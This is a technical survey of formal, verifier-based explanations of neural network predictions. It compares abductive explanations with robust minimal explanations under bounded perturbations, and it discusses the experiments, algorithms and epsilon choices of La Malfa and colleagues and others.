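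There may be no direction in which the score keeps falling, though. The score max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 0.5 equals the absolute value of x plus 0.5, so it eventually rises whichever way x moves and is never below 0.5. The class is always "yes", and freeing x cannot change it, even though x has no bounds. The argument also doesn't cover bounded features. Hein and colleagues note that their result does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Gomes and colleagues' definition of an abductive explanation gives every feature a lower and an upper limit, so "any value" there means any value within a known range.

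La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* that, for embeddings, the explanation would contain every word of the text in most cases, because guaranteeing a prediction over an entire continuous space with many dimensions is hard and often impossible. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation was the whole review even when the embedding of each free word could move by at most ε = 0.1.

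By the condition above, it must then be possible to flip the prediction by changing any one of the ten words alone, including "of" and "the". These flips remain possible when the embeddings can move without limit, so the whole review is also the only explanation under the original, unrestricted definition.

Limiting the changes does not shrink the explanation if the limit is too loose. In the three-feature model with threshold 6.5, changing c alone can still flip the class under any limit of 0.5 or more, so the explanation remains {a, b, c}. La Malfa and colleagues found that explanations grew with the limit, from 5 ± 5 words at ε = 0.01 to 7.5 ± 2.5 words at ε = 0.1.

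### How long the first explanations were

Tests by Ignatiev and colleagues on twelve tabular datasets show how common long explanations are for small networks. The table lists the number of features in the minimal explanations their deletion algorithm found.

| Dataset | Features | Shortest | Average | Longest | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 9 | 4 | 7.82 | 9 | 87% |
| auto | 25 | 14 | 19.99 | 25 | 80% |
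| cleveland | 13 | 7 | 9.23 | 13 | 71% |
| cleve | 13 | 4 | 8.62 | 13 | 66% |
| australian | 14 | 1 | 8.79 | 14 | 63% |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 3 | 8.13 | 13 | 63% |
| backache | 32 | 13 | 19.28 | 26 | 60% |
| hepatitis | 19 | 6 | 11.42 | 19 | 60% |
| glass2 | 9 | 2 | 5.20 | 9 | 58% |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 3 | 5.15 | 9 | 57% |
| spect | 22 | 3 | 7.31 | 20 | 33% |
| voting | 16 | 3 | 4.56 | 11 | 29% |

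In every dataset except backache, spect and voting, at least one of the rows had an explanation that covered the whole input. This was nine of the twelve datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues reported that explanations covered between 28.5% and 86.7% of the input on average, depending on the dataset, with a mean of 60.5%. They considered this a reasonable reduction that may help a person interpret the result.

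On the handwritten digits, the average explanation kept between 46.4% and 80.3% of the pixels, or roughly 364 to 630 out of 784. Large explanations were therefore common in these tests, but an explanation covering the whole image was the extreme case.

Explanations of the same network's predictions can be very short or very long. On the australian dataset, one row needed only one feature, while another needed all 14. Every row has the same number of features, so the difference probably comes from the rows' margins and how far each feature is from its worst value.

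The size of an explanation also depends on the model. Each row of the voting dataset gives a US House member's record on 16 key votes, and the model predicts the member's party. For one Republican's record, Shih, Choi and Darwiche found that the smallest explanation of a Bayesian network's prediction contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues later trained four neural networks on the data and explained their predictions for the same record with only three to five votes. They suggested that neural networks may generalize better, but one record is too little evidence for that.

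If a minimal explanation contains every feature, then the minimum explanation must too. CPLEX, the MILP solver in these tests, finished computing minimum explanations for seven of the nine datasets with whole-input cases. As expected, the longest minimum explanation contained every feature in all seven. CPLEX ran out of time on the other two, australian and auto, but the proof implies that their longest minimum explanations have 14 and 25 features, respectively.

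Even where shorter explanations exist, a perfect search finds ones that are only slightly shorter. On the nine datasets that CPLEX finished, minimal explanations kept an average of about 58% of the features, and minimum explanations, the smallest possible, kept 52.6%. Most of the length therefore came from the models and the inputs, not from an unlucky traversal order.

### Is a whole-input explanation useless?

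A strong objection to long explanations is that, as rules, they apply to fewer inputs. With n features that are each 0 or 1, an explanation that fixes k of them covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs, so one that fixes all n covers only the original. La Malfa and colleagues prefer short explanations because they cover more inputs and are easier for people to interpret. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) suggests that explanations which allow unbounded changes may be too coarse to be useful.

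A whole-input explanation can be defended on the grounds that it is true and that its length correctly reflects the model's sensitivity. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) says that minimality makes an explanation identify the inputs a model actually relies on. A whole-input explanation does this too if it is minimal, and proving that it is minimal requires a counterexample for every feature. These counterexamples show how the model behaves near this input.

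Some evidence suggests that an explanation's length can help detect wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) explained predictions of handwritten digits while letting each pixel outside the explanation change by at most 5%. The explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. After adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images to make a network less sensitive, the averages fell to 128 and 311. In another test, they gave a digit classifier photos of everyday objects and traffic signs. Ranking images by explanation length separated digits from objects with a score of 93% and from traffic signs with a score of 98%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

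These results support the defense only for small changes. Most users would care if a 5% change could flip a prediction, but if the flip requires an enormous change, a long explanation may reflect only the size of the domain. The linear model with unbounded features is the clearest case, because all its inputs have the same explanation, so length cannot distinguish between them.

Even a true whole-input explanation leaves out most of what the explainer has found, because it lists the features that can flip the prediction but not the values that do so. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues give an example in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* with two features, a driver's age group and the color of the car. A simple list of rules, not a neural network, classifies a young adult with a red car as an accident risk. Changing either the age group to "adult" or the color to silver flips the class, so the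 only abductive explanation contains both features.

Izza and colleagues then replace each fixed value with a set of safe values. Under the resulting rule, any young adult or senior with a red, blue, green or black car is an accident risk. The rule still mentions both features, but it covers eight of the 18 possible inputs instead of one, and those eight are all the inputs in this model's risk class. So the objection is right that a user learns very little from a bare list of every feature, but this is partly because of the format. The user would learn much more from the counterexamples that prove the list minimal, or from the sets of safe values.

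### Flips from inputs that would never occur

The defense is also weaker if the flips come from inputs that the model will never receive. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a classifier that tells images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels may guarantee the class "0" among all real images of the two digits. But the free pixels can also form part of another digit, or of a cat, and the classifier may label the resulting image "1". The set is then not sufficient, and the explainer has to fix more pixels because of images that nobody intended the model to handle.

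How realistic a flip is depends on why the explanation is long. When the margin is thin, changing one feature is enough to flip the prediction, and the changed input may be ordinary. A patient record that differs from the original in one test result could easily belong to another patient. In the 784-pixel example, a flip takes at least 40 black pixels in a white image, possibly scattered in a pattern that no camera or pen would produce. With unbounded embeddings, a flip may need a vector so far from the embedding of every real word that no text could produce it. Even a vector within 0.1 of the original may not be the embedding of any word, because the vocabulary is finite and the space around each word is continuous.

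A change to a single feature can be impossible too, if the features depend on each other. Suppose a table records the same quantity in two columns, x and y, and a model predicts "yes" when

$$x + y - 1.5$$

is positive. At (1, 1) the score is 0.5. Setting either column to 0 lowers it to −0.5, so the only abductive explanation is the whole input. But x and y are equal in every real row, and both counterexamples violate this. Among the rows that can occur, fixing either column fixes the other, so {x} and {y} would each be sufficient.

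Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, say that the usual definitions of an explanation suit independent features, and show that ignoring constraints between features can make the number of redundant explanations explode. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) notes that explanations with many variables may be too large to understand, and that ignoring the constraints can make them even larger.

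Filtering by the network's own confidence does not reliably remove such inputs. Hein and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. An impossible input can therefore flip the prediction and receive a very confident label. One could use a separate model to detect impossible inputs, but Amir and colleagues point out that this can be harder than the original classification task.

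Ignatiev and colleagues did not report how many of the flips that made their explanations long came from realistic inputs. Their nine whole-input cases could therefore include both models that are sensitive to ordinary changes and models that fail only on impossible inputs. The distinction matters less if an attacker can choose the input or a broken sensor can produce arbitrary values, because the model may then receive inputs that never occur in normal use.

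## How do robust minimal explanations differ from abductive ones?

A robust minimal explanation guarantees the prediction only against limited changes to the free features, while an abductive explanation guarantees it against every possible change. In the definition of a sufficient set, the perturbation set Ω(v) replaces the feature space 𝔽, so for an input v with class c, a set X of features is now sufficient if

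$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \Omega(\mathbf{v}).\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c\big).$$

The rest of the definition stays the same.

In the three-feature model with the score 4a + 2b + c − 6.5, the input (1, 1, 1) has a margin of 0.5, and its only abductive explanation is {a, b, c}. If each free feature can move by at most ε = 0.1, freeing a lowers the worst-case score by 0.4, freeing b by 0.2, and freeing c by 0.1. Freeing a alone, or b and c together, keeps the score positive, but freeing a with either of the others uses up the whole margin. The robust minimal explanations are therefore the sets left fixed, {b, c} and {a}.

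These shorter explanations have a weaker guarantee. If {a} were an abductive explanation, every input with a = 1 would get the class "yes", but the input (1, 0, 0) has a score of −2.5 and gets the class "no". As a robust explanation, {a} covers only the inputs where b and c are also at least 0.9. Marques-Silva describes this as a trade-off, since the explanation is not globally valid but can be computed with existing tools for testing adversarial robustness (whether small changes can flip a prediction). A reader therefore needs to know the perturbation set as well as the listed features.

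A robust explanation can also be empty, which happens when no allowed change flips the prediction even if every feature is free to vary. Wu and colleagues treat this case as having no valid explanation and advise a larger ε. An abductive explanation is empty only if the model gives every input the same class.

Papers differ on whether each feature has its own limit. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, limit the distance between the whole changed input and the original. Their example has three unbounded features and predicts class 1 when

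$$0 < x_1 < 2 \quad \text{and} \quad 4x_1 \geq x_2 + x_3.$$

At (1, 1, 1), changing any one feature can flip the class, so the only abductive explanation contains all three. If the changes may add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough to guarantee the class, because x₂ + x₃ can then reach at most 3 and the class flips only if that sum exceeds 4. The free features share this limit on total change. If each feature had its own limit instead, freeing another feature would never reduce how far the others could move.

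The distance can also be the number of features that change. If all of them may change, the distance sets no limit, so the original abductive explanations are a special case of Huang and Marques-Silva's definition, as they note.

### Which changes to a text count?

La Malfa and colleagues developed their version for text, where the features are words. The network receives each word as an embedding with d coordinates, and the explainer fixes or frees all d coordinates together. For each word w, a set B(w) contains the vectors that may replace its embedding. The perturbation set for the text consists of all combinations of these vectors, so each word has its own limit on how much it can change.

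They define two versions of B(w). The *ε-ball* contains every vector within a distance ε of the word's embedding x_w:

$$B(w) = \{\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{R}^d : \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_w\|_p \leq \varepsilon\},$$

where p selects the way of measuring distance. The *k-nearest-neighbor box* starts from the vocabulary instead. It takes the k words whose embeddings are closest to w and draws the smallest box that contains them, with one range per coordinate.

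Suppose a two-dimensional embedding places "good" at (1.0, 1.0), "nice" at (1.2, 0.9) and "great" at (0.9, 1.4). The box around these words runs from 0.9 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0.9 to 1.4 in the second. It also contains the corner (1.2, 1.4), which may not be the embedding of any word.

The box is larger than needed to cover the substitutions, but a verifier handles separate ranges more efficiently than a tighter shape. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their tests because k was easier to interpret and tune than ε, and because verification was faster.

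With k = 15 and ten free words, there are more than 500 billion ways to replace those words with their neighbors. A proof over the boxes covers all the resulting texts, along with every vector in between, and can take just one query.

The vectors in between are also a weakness. The box is continuous by definition, although Wu and colleagues call it "intrinsically discrete", and nearly all of its points match no word. Later the same year, two of the researchers behind the method, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, criticized this kind of guarantee in *The King is Naked* (2021). They point out that if the prediction flips at a vector that is not a word, the proof can fail for a region in which every real word is safe. The explainer may then have to fix an extra word. Limiting the changes therefore reduces the problem of impossible inputs but doesn't remove it.

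They also object that replacing single words does not cover paraphrases, so a guarantee for "the movie was good" may extend to "the film was nice" but not to "an enjoyable thriller". They add that embeddings can place "good" near "bad", because the two words appear in similar contexts. A model should change its prediction when one replaces the other, so an explanation that must guarantee the same prediction after the replacement will be too long. The 2021 tests partly avoided this problem by training the embeddings on the sentiment task, which tends to group words by the class they indicate.

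### The cost of a word

Several sufficient sets may exist for the same text, and La Malfa and colleagues let the user choose among them with a *cost function*, which assigns a positive number to each word. Their explanation is a sufficient set with the lowest total cost:

$$X^* \in \underset{X \subseteq F}{\arg\min} \sum_{w \in X} \text{cost}(w) \quad \text{such that } X \text{ is sufficient over } \Omega(\mathbf{v}).$$

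If all words have the same cost, the explanation with the lowest total cost is a minimum explanation. With other costs, it may not be the shortest. In the three-feature example, {a} has the lowest total cost when the costs are equal, but if a has a cost of 3 and b and c have a cost of 1 each, {b, c} has a lower total. A user could assign a high cost to words like "of" and "the", which tell a reader little.

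The sufficient set with the lowest total cost is always minimal. Every word has a positive cost, so if a word could be dropped and the set were still sufficient, the smaller set would have a lower total cost.

La Malfa and colleagues call the result an "optimal robust explanation". Wu and colleagues use the same name in their work on images but require only a minimal set, because searches for a minimum set often don't finish on large models with many features.

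### Why it is still an abductive explanation

In the abductive definition, C is a set of equations that fix features, N describes the network, and E states the prediction. C is sufficient if C and N together entail E, which can also be written as

$$C \models (N \rightarrow E).$$

La Malfa and colleagues add one constraint, B, which states that every word's vector lies in its set B(w). Their Proposition 1 shows that a robust explanation is a cheapest set C for which

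$$C \models \big((B \wedge N) \rightarrow E\big).$$

The formula on the right means "if the input lies in the perturbation set, the prediction holds". A robust explanation of the prediction is therefore an abductive explanation of this weaker statement.

When the words in the explanation are fixed, the implication holds for any vectors the other words take. If some vector lies outside its set, B is false, so the implication is true whatever the network predicts. If all the vectors lie inside their sets, the definition of a robust explanation guarantees the prediction. No word can be dropped from a robust minimal explanation, so it is also a prime implicant of the formula, just as an abductive explanation is a prime implicant of N → E.

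The two kinds of explanation belong to one family, and results about one often carry over to the other. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that hitting-set duality carries over if the abductive and contrastive explanations use the same limit. In the three-feature model with ε = 0.1, the contrastive explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}, and their minimal hitting sets are {a} and {b, c}, as the duality implies.

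The user chooses B, and it moves with the input being explained. In the logic, B resembles a constraint that rules out impossible inputs, such as a rule that two columns of a table are always equal, but such a rule is a fact about the data and applies to every input. If the rule is false, the explanation is wrong. B can't be false in that sense and can fall short only by covering too few of the changes the user cares about.

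The worst-case difficulty also stays the same under the limit. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that finding a minimum robust explanation of a ReLU network is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as it is for unlimited changes. Approximating the minimum size to within a factor of almost √n, where n is the number of features, is just as hard. In practice, a small perturbation set often makes verification easier, because many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the set and the solver doesn't have to try both possibilities for them.

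### Hitting sets with sparse attacks

A robust explanation is a kind of abductive explanation, so La Malfa and colleagues could compute it by adapting existing algorithms. The first was the hitting-set algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues used in 2018, which builds up an explanation from the words that each counterexample changes.

This procedure often failed to finish when ε or k was large. The verifier returns any counterexample it finds, even one that changes many words, and such a counterexample rules out few explanations. With ten words, there are 1,024 possible explanations. A counterexample that changes all ten words rules out only the empty set. One that changes two words rules out the 256 sets that contain neither word, and one that changes a single word rules out the 512 sets that don't contain it.

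La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a search for *sparse adversarial attacks*, counterexamples that change only a few words. The search picks some words at random and moves their embeddings, within the allowed limits, in the direction that most harms the prediction. If the prediction flips, the search tries again with fewer words. Otherwise, it tries other words until it runs out of attempts.

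An attack only requires running the network and computing gradients, so it takes much less compute than a verifier query. Every successful attack finds a real counterexample, so adding it to the collection cannot make the final answer wrong. But a failed attack does not rule out a counterexample, so the verifier still has to confirm the explanation at the end.

### Branch-and-bound

The other algorithm comes from 2012 work by Isil Dillig and colleagues on *minimum satisfying assignments*. Such an assignment fixes the set of variables with the smallest total weight that makes a formula true whatever values the other variables take. By Proposition 1, a robust explanation is exactly a minimum satisfying assignment for the formula (B ∧ N) → E, as long as the fixed words keep their actual embeddings.

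The algorithm looks for the most expensive set of words that can safely be free, and the remaining words form the explanation. It picks a word and considers two branches, one that frees the word and one that keeps it fixed, and then does the same with the next word. Exploring every branch would take exponential time, so the algorithm uses two ways to stop early:

- It abandons a branch if freeing all the undecided words there could not beat the best set found so far.
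- Each time it frees a word, it tests the undecided words and removes those that can no longer be freed.

In the three-feature example with ε = 0.1 and equal costs, the algorithm might free a first. Neither b nor c can then be freed, so this branch ends with one free feature. The branch that keeps a fixed still has two candidates, b and c, so it could improve on the current best of one. Both can be freed, and the explanation is {a}.

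La Malfa and colleagues reported the following times, in seconds, for texts that the attacks helped to solve. The time limit was two hours.

| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with attacks | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | timeout | 79.2 | 0.79 |
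| "so your entire day was spent doing chores ay??!!" | 0.1 | timeout | 1,520.80 | 0.44 |
| "I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak" | 0.05 | timeout | 159.11 | 930.83 |

The attacks made the hitting-set algorithm about ten times faster on the first two texts and let it finish the other three. Branch-and-bound was even faster on three of the five texts, including one where it was more than 3,000 times faster, but much slower on the other two. In a separate comparison at ε = 0.05, branch-and-bound averaged 176 seconds and the hitting-set algorithm averaged 340, with a spread about as large as the average for both. It is hard to predict which algorithm will suit a given text.

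Both algorithms used the verifiers Marabou and Neurify. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It needed a lot of memory for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at each position in the text. Neurify handled convolutional networks more efficiently but accepted only square grids as input, which is awkward for text.

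### The texts and the networks

The tests used 40 texts from each of three sentiment analysis datasets: movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), tweets, and longer movie reviews from IMDB. The SST and Twitter texts had 10 to 50 words and the IMDB texts 25 to 100. Half the texts were positive and half negative. La Malfa and colleagues picked the texts by hand and included difficult cases such as double negations, so the results may not be typical of the datasets.

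The networks were fully connected or convolutional, with three to six layers and up to about 20,000 parameters. Their accuracy on test data ranged from 69% to 89%. Each word had an embedding of only five numbers, which kept verification manageable, but a 100-word text still gave the verifier 500 input values.

La Malfa and colleagues describe these networks as beyond the reach of earlier formal explainers. The networks were deeper than the 2018 ones, but the largest were not much bigger. A 2018 digit classifier with 784 input pixels and 20 hidden units had more than 15,000 weights, and no solver found a minimum explanation for it. One important difference is the number of features, since a text of 100 words has far fewer possible explanations than an image of 784 pixels.

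More accurate models tended to have explanations that made more sense, while those of weaker models sometimes included words such as "film" and "and". The researchers judged this by reading selected examples and did not measure it. Explanations can also help with debugging. In one example, a network labeled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and the explanation suggested that it had treated "not" as a negative word and missed the double negation.

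### How many anchors were robust?

La Malfa and colleagues also used the Anchors method to compute explanations for SST and Twitter texts, and checked whether each one was sufficient under the new definition, which requires it to guarantee the prediction over the boxes around the other words. An anchor's precision, by contrast, is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a language model replaces the words outside the anchor.

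| Network | Dataset | Average precision | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

If each test used all 40 texts, 12.5% is five anchors and 7.5% is three. The convolutional networks look worse, but their test was also harder because their boxes contained 25 neighbors instead of 15.

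La Malfa and colleagues had expected precise anchors to be fairly robust, because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts that the language model can produce. One likely reason for the gap is that precision is an average over real words, whereas an anchor fails if the boxes contain a single bad vector. The researchers did not report how many failures came from vectors that match real words. The figures therefore show that high precision does not guarantee robustness over the boxes, but they do not measure how often a realistic change of wording would flip the prediction. The researchers add that Anchors was not designed to provide such a guarantee.

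A robust explanation provably has a precision of 1 under any distribution that stays inside the perturbation set. Its precision can be lower when a language model generates the words, because the model can produce words far outside that set, where the guarantee does not apply.

Results for Anchors vary widely with the test. Bassan and colleagues applied Anchors to BERT, a much larger language model, and replaced the words outside the anchor at random. On movie reviews, 89% of the anchors preserved the prediction, but on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, only 35% did. On images, they used an attack that changed the pixels outside the anchor by up to 0.12, and 97.5% of the anchors for handwritten digits preserved the prediction. The true share for the digits could be lower, because an attack can miss counterexamples that a verifier would find.

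### Repairing an anchor

When an anchor fails the test, La Malfa and colleagues repair it with an *include constraint*, which requires the explanation to contain certain words. The algorithm searches only sets that contain the whole anchor and returns the sufficient set with the lowest cost. If every word has the same cost, this adds the fewest possible words. A solution always exists, because the whole text contains the anchor and is sufficient.

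In the three-feature example with ε = 0.1, suppose the anchor is {c}. It is not sufficient, because freeing a and b together can lower the score by 0.6 and the margin is only 0.5. Adding either a or b makes it sufficient. The result {b, c} is minimal, but {a, c} is not, because a alone is sufficient. A repaired anchor is therefore guaranteed to be sufficient, but it can contain an unnecessary feature from the original anchor.

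### Testing for protected words

An *exclude constraint* instead forbids certain words. La Malfa and colleagues use it to test whether a prediction depends on *protected* words, such as a film director's name, that should not affect it. Following Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, they call a prediction biased if an allowed change to the protected words alone can flip it.

According to their Proposition 2, a prediction is biased exactly when every robust explanation contains a protected word. If some explanation contains none, fixing all the unprotected words also guarantees the prediction, because fixing more words never breaks a guarantee. Changing only the protected words then cannot flip the prediction. Conversely, if no such change can flip it, the unprotected words together guarantee the prediction, and some subset of them is an explanation.

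Finding a protected word in one explanation is not enough, because another explanation might leave it out. To search for an explanation with no protected words, La Malfa and colleagues give each protected word a cost higher than that of all the unprotected words combined. If the lowest-cost explanation still contains a protected word, every explanation contains at least one. The proof also shows that a single verifier query can determine whether an explanation with no protected words exists, by fixing every unprotected word and letting the protected ones vary.

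One example is the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", with "Derrida" as the protected word. At ε = 0.05, the explanation found contained seven of the ten words, and every possible explanation had to include the name. A small change to the name's embedding alone was therefore enough to flip the prediction. This shows that the network is sensitive to the word, but it does not show that the network would treat another philosopher differently, because the changed embedding may not be that of another name.

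Whether a network is judged biased also depends on the perturbation set. In a sentence about the film *Frida*, the names of the people involved counted as a source of bias when each word could move within a box around its 375 nearest neighbors. A box that large may contain words with little connection to the original, and a network that fails this test could still pass with a box around fewer neighbors.

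## How large a change should an explanation withstand?

No single limit suits every use, and the choice of limit can determine which features an explanation contains. The three-feature model with the score 4a + 2b + c − 6.5 has a margin of 0.5 at the input (1, 1, 1). If each free feature may change by at most ε, freeing a lowers the worst-case score by 4ε, freeing b by 2ε and freeing c by ε.

At ε = 0.2, these drops are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Freeing b or c alone is safe but freeing both is not, so the minimal explanations are {a, c} and {a, b}. At ε = 0.12, the drops shrink to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.12. Freeing a alone is now safe, and so is freeing b and c together, so the minimal explanations are {b, c} and {a}. At ε = 0.05, the three drops total only 0.35, so every feature can be free and the explanation is empty.

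The same arithmetic gives the result for every other limit (the boundaries are rounded).

| ε | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| below 0.071 | ∅ |
| 0.071 to 0.083 | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| 0.083 to 0.1 | {a}, {b} |
| 0.1 to 0.125 | {a}, {b, c} |
| 0.125 to 0.167 | {a} |
| 0.167 to 0.25 | {a, b}, {a, c} |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | {a, b} |
| 0.5 and above | {a, b, c} |

A set that is sufficient at one ε is also sufficient at every smaller ε, so the minimum explanation never gets shorter as ε grows, but a minimal explanation can. If the deletion algorithm tries to free a first, it returns {b, c} at ε = 0.12 but {a} at ε = 0.15, because it cannot free a at the larger ε. The second explanation is shorter and has the stronger guarantee.

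The number of explanations can also rise or fall as ε grows. Here it goes from three to two to one and then back to two, although Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never falls. Their formal result instead concerns the collection of feature sets that can flip the prediction, which only grows.

With many features, a small difference in ε can matter a great deal. The linear model with 784 equal pixels gives each pixel a weight of 0.05 and has a margin of 2. Freeing k pixels is safe if

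$$0.05\,\varepsilon\,k < 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k < \frac{40}{\varepsilon}.$$

| ε | Free pixels | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 745 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 705 |
| 0.2 | 199 | 585 |
| 0.1 | 399 | 385 |
| 0.06 | 666 | 118 |
| 0.05 | 784 | 0 |

Halving the limit from 1 to 0.5 removes only 40 pixels from the explanation, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 removes all 385 that are left.

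An empty explanation means only that the input is robust at that ε, not that the model ignores its input. In the three-feature model, the explanation is empty at ε = 0.05, yet lowering a alone to 0.87 changes the class. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a two-feature example in which the explanation is empty at ε = 0.5 and contains the first feature at ε = 0.7. That explanation stays the same for every larger ε and is also the abductive explanation.

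### Lengths on real networks

La Malfa and colleagues measured the effect on sentiment networks by letting each free word's embedding move by up to ε. The times are in seconds.

| ε | Words in the explanation | Branch-and-bound | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8.08 ± 7.9 | 63.70 ± 63.69 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176.22 ± 175.92 | 339.96 ± 334.66 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 | 3,563.4 ± 3,535.84 |

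The ± figures are probably ranges, not standard deviations. Read that way, all three explanation lengths have a maximum of exactly 10 words, and the worked examples next to the table use 10-word inputs. The longest time would be 7,099 seconds, just under the two-hour limit the researchers set in a related test. If the figures are ranges, the first number in each cell is a midpoint, not an average. It would also mean that some explanations at ε = 0.01 were empty while others contained the whole text, and that at ε = 0.1 even the shortest had five words.

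Run time grew much faster than explanation length. As ε rose tenfold, the midpoint run time rose about 300-fold for branch-and-bound and 56-fold for hitting sets. For a network that reads 50 words, La Malfa and colleagues also plotted the explanations of two movie reviews against ε and k, the number of neighboring words that each box must contain. The explanations grew with both. For some ranges of ε, the search ran out of time and found no explanation.

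Wu and colleagues mapped how the explanation of one handwritten 0 changes with ε. They used VeriX, their explainer for image networks, and lowered ε from 100% of the brightness range to 10% and then to 5%. Each pixel's color in the map marks the largest ε at which the explanation leaves that pixel out. The explanation left out some pixels even at 100% and still included others at 5%. The shape of the 0 is visible in the map, which suggests that the network is most sensitive around the strokes. At 1%, the explanation left out every pixel.

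Each color in such a map belongs to a separate guarantee, so the prediction may not hold if every pixel changes by its color's limit at once. In the three-feature model, c alone can safely change by 0.4, and b and c can safely change together by 0.15 each. But if b drops by 0.15 and c by 0.4, the score falls by 0.7 and the class flips.

### What the limit gives up

A robust explanation covers only a neighborhood of one input. In the 784-pixel model at ε = 0.1, the explanation fixes 385 pixels, and the other 399 may each vary over a tenth of its range. The guarantee covers a fraction of 10⁻³⁹⁹ of the images that agree with the original on the 385 fixed pixels. It doesn't apply to changes larger than ε, so the prediction may flip just past that limit or never flip at all.

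The number ε also has no meaning without the way of measuring distance. Suppose that ε limits the Euclidean distance between the original image and the changed one, so that all the free pixels share it. The worst case spreads the change evenly and lowers the score by

$$0.05\,\varepsilon\sqrt{k}.$$

With a Euclidean limit of ε = 0.1, this is at most 0.14, so the explanation is empty. A separate limit of 0.1 on each pixel gives an explanation of 385 pixels. The Euclidean limit has to be raised to 2 to give an explanation of that size.

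If ε limits the sum of all the changes, the explanation jumps in size instead of growing gradually. It is empty for any ε below 40, because no change that small can reduce the margin to zero. At 40 or more, it contains 745 pixels, the same as with no limit.

Robust explanations also depend on the units of the features. Suppose feature a is recorded on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The model then needs a weight of 0.4 instead of 4 to compute the same score, so a limit of ε = 0.2 lets a lower the score by only 0.08. Freeing a and b together can lower the score by at most 0.48, and freeing a and c by at most 0.28, so both are safe. The minimal explanations become {c} and {b}, and a is no longer in any of them, although it was in every one at ε = 0.2 before the change of units. An abductive explanation would be the same in either unit, because it lets freed features take any value,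 regardless of scale.

Wu and colleagues limited the change to 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. Their explanations averaged 181 pixels for digits and 357 for signs. Because the limits differ by a factor of ten, these sizes cannot be compared to tell which network relies on more of its input.

The guarantee also requires the fixed features to stay exactly the same. In another test, Wu and colleagues explained a network that uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the center of a taxiway. They chose a limit of 5% and suggest that the estimate will remain acceptable under modest changes, such as different brightness due to the weather. Their proof does not cover such changes in brightness, because different weather would also change the fixed pixels. To guarantee the estimate under a change in overall brightness, a verifier would have to check that change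 directly.

### A concession or an improvement?

Researchers defend the limit in two ways that are easy to confuse. One defense is practical and accepts the trade-off that Marques-Silva describes, giving up global validity to make explanations feasible to compute. Any progress in robustness tools then carries over to explanations, because computing an explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the number of queries. On this view, an explanation that held for every input would still be better if someone could compute it.

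The other defense is that an unlimited guarantee is the wrong goal. Wu and colleagues write that allowing every possible input is "not necessary or realistic", and La Malfa and colleagues say that unbounded changes may be inappropriate for some applications. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, combine the two defenses and call the bounded version "more feasible and generalizable". The bounded version is more general in at least one sense, because a large enough ε can give the original definition. This happens when the features have bounded ranges and only changes within the input domain count, as in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), since ε can then cover the whole domain.

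The practical argument has better evidence. In La Malfa and colleagues' experiments, run times rise steeply with ε. Huang and Marques-Silva also found that explanations for aircraft collision avoidance networks took longer to compute when ε was 0.1 than when it was 0.05, because the solver had a larger space to search.

Leaving out unrealistic inputs is reasonable, but distance is a crude way to identify them, because a small ε excludes many realistic inputs and still includes unrealistic ones. People often write digits in slightly different places, but moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right turns some black pixels white, which puts the image far outside a 5% limit. The same limit admits speckled patterns that no pen would produce. Marques-Silva also acknowledges that many inputs in the feature space are unrealistic, but points to a different solution, which is to infer constraints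 on the inputs and compute explanations that respect them.

The two defenses also lead to different values of ε. Someone who cares mainly about feasibility will lower ε until the verifier finishes, while someone who cares about realism will set it by how much the inputs vary in use, even if the queries become slow. If a paper gives only the value of ε, readers can't tell which way it was chosen.

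### Robust at one input, not everywhere

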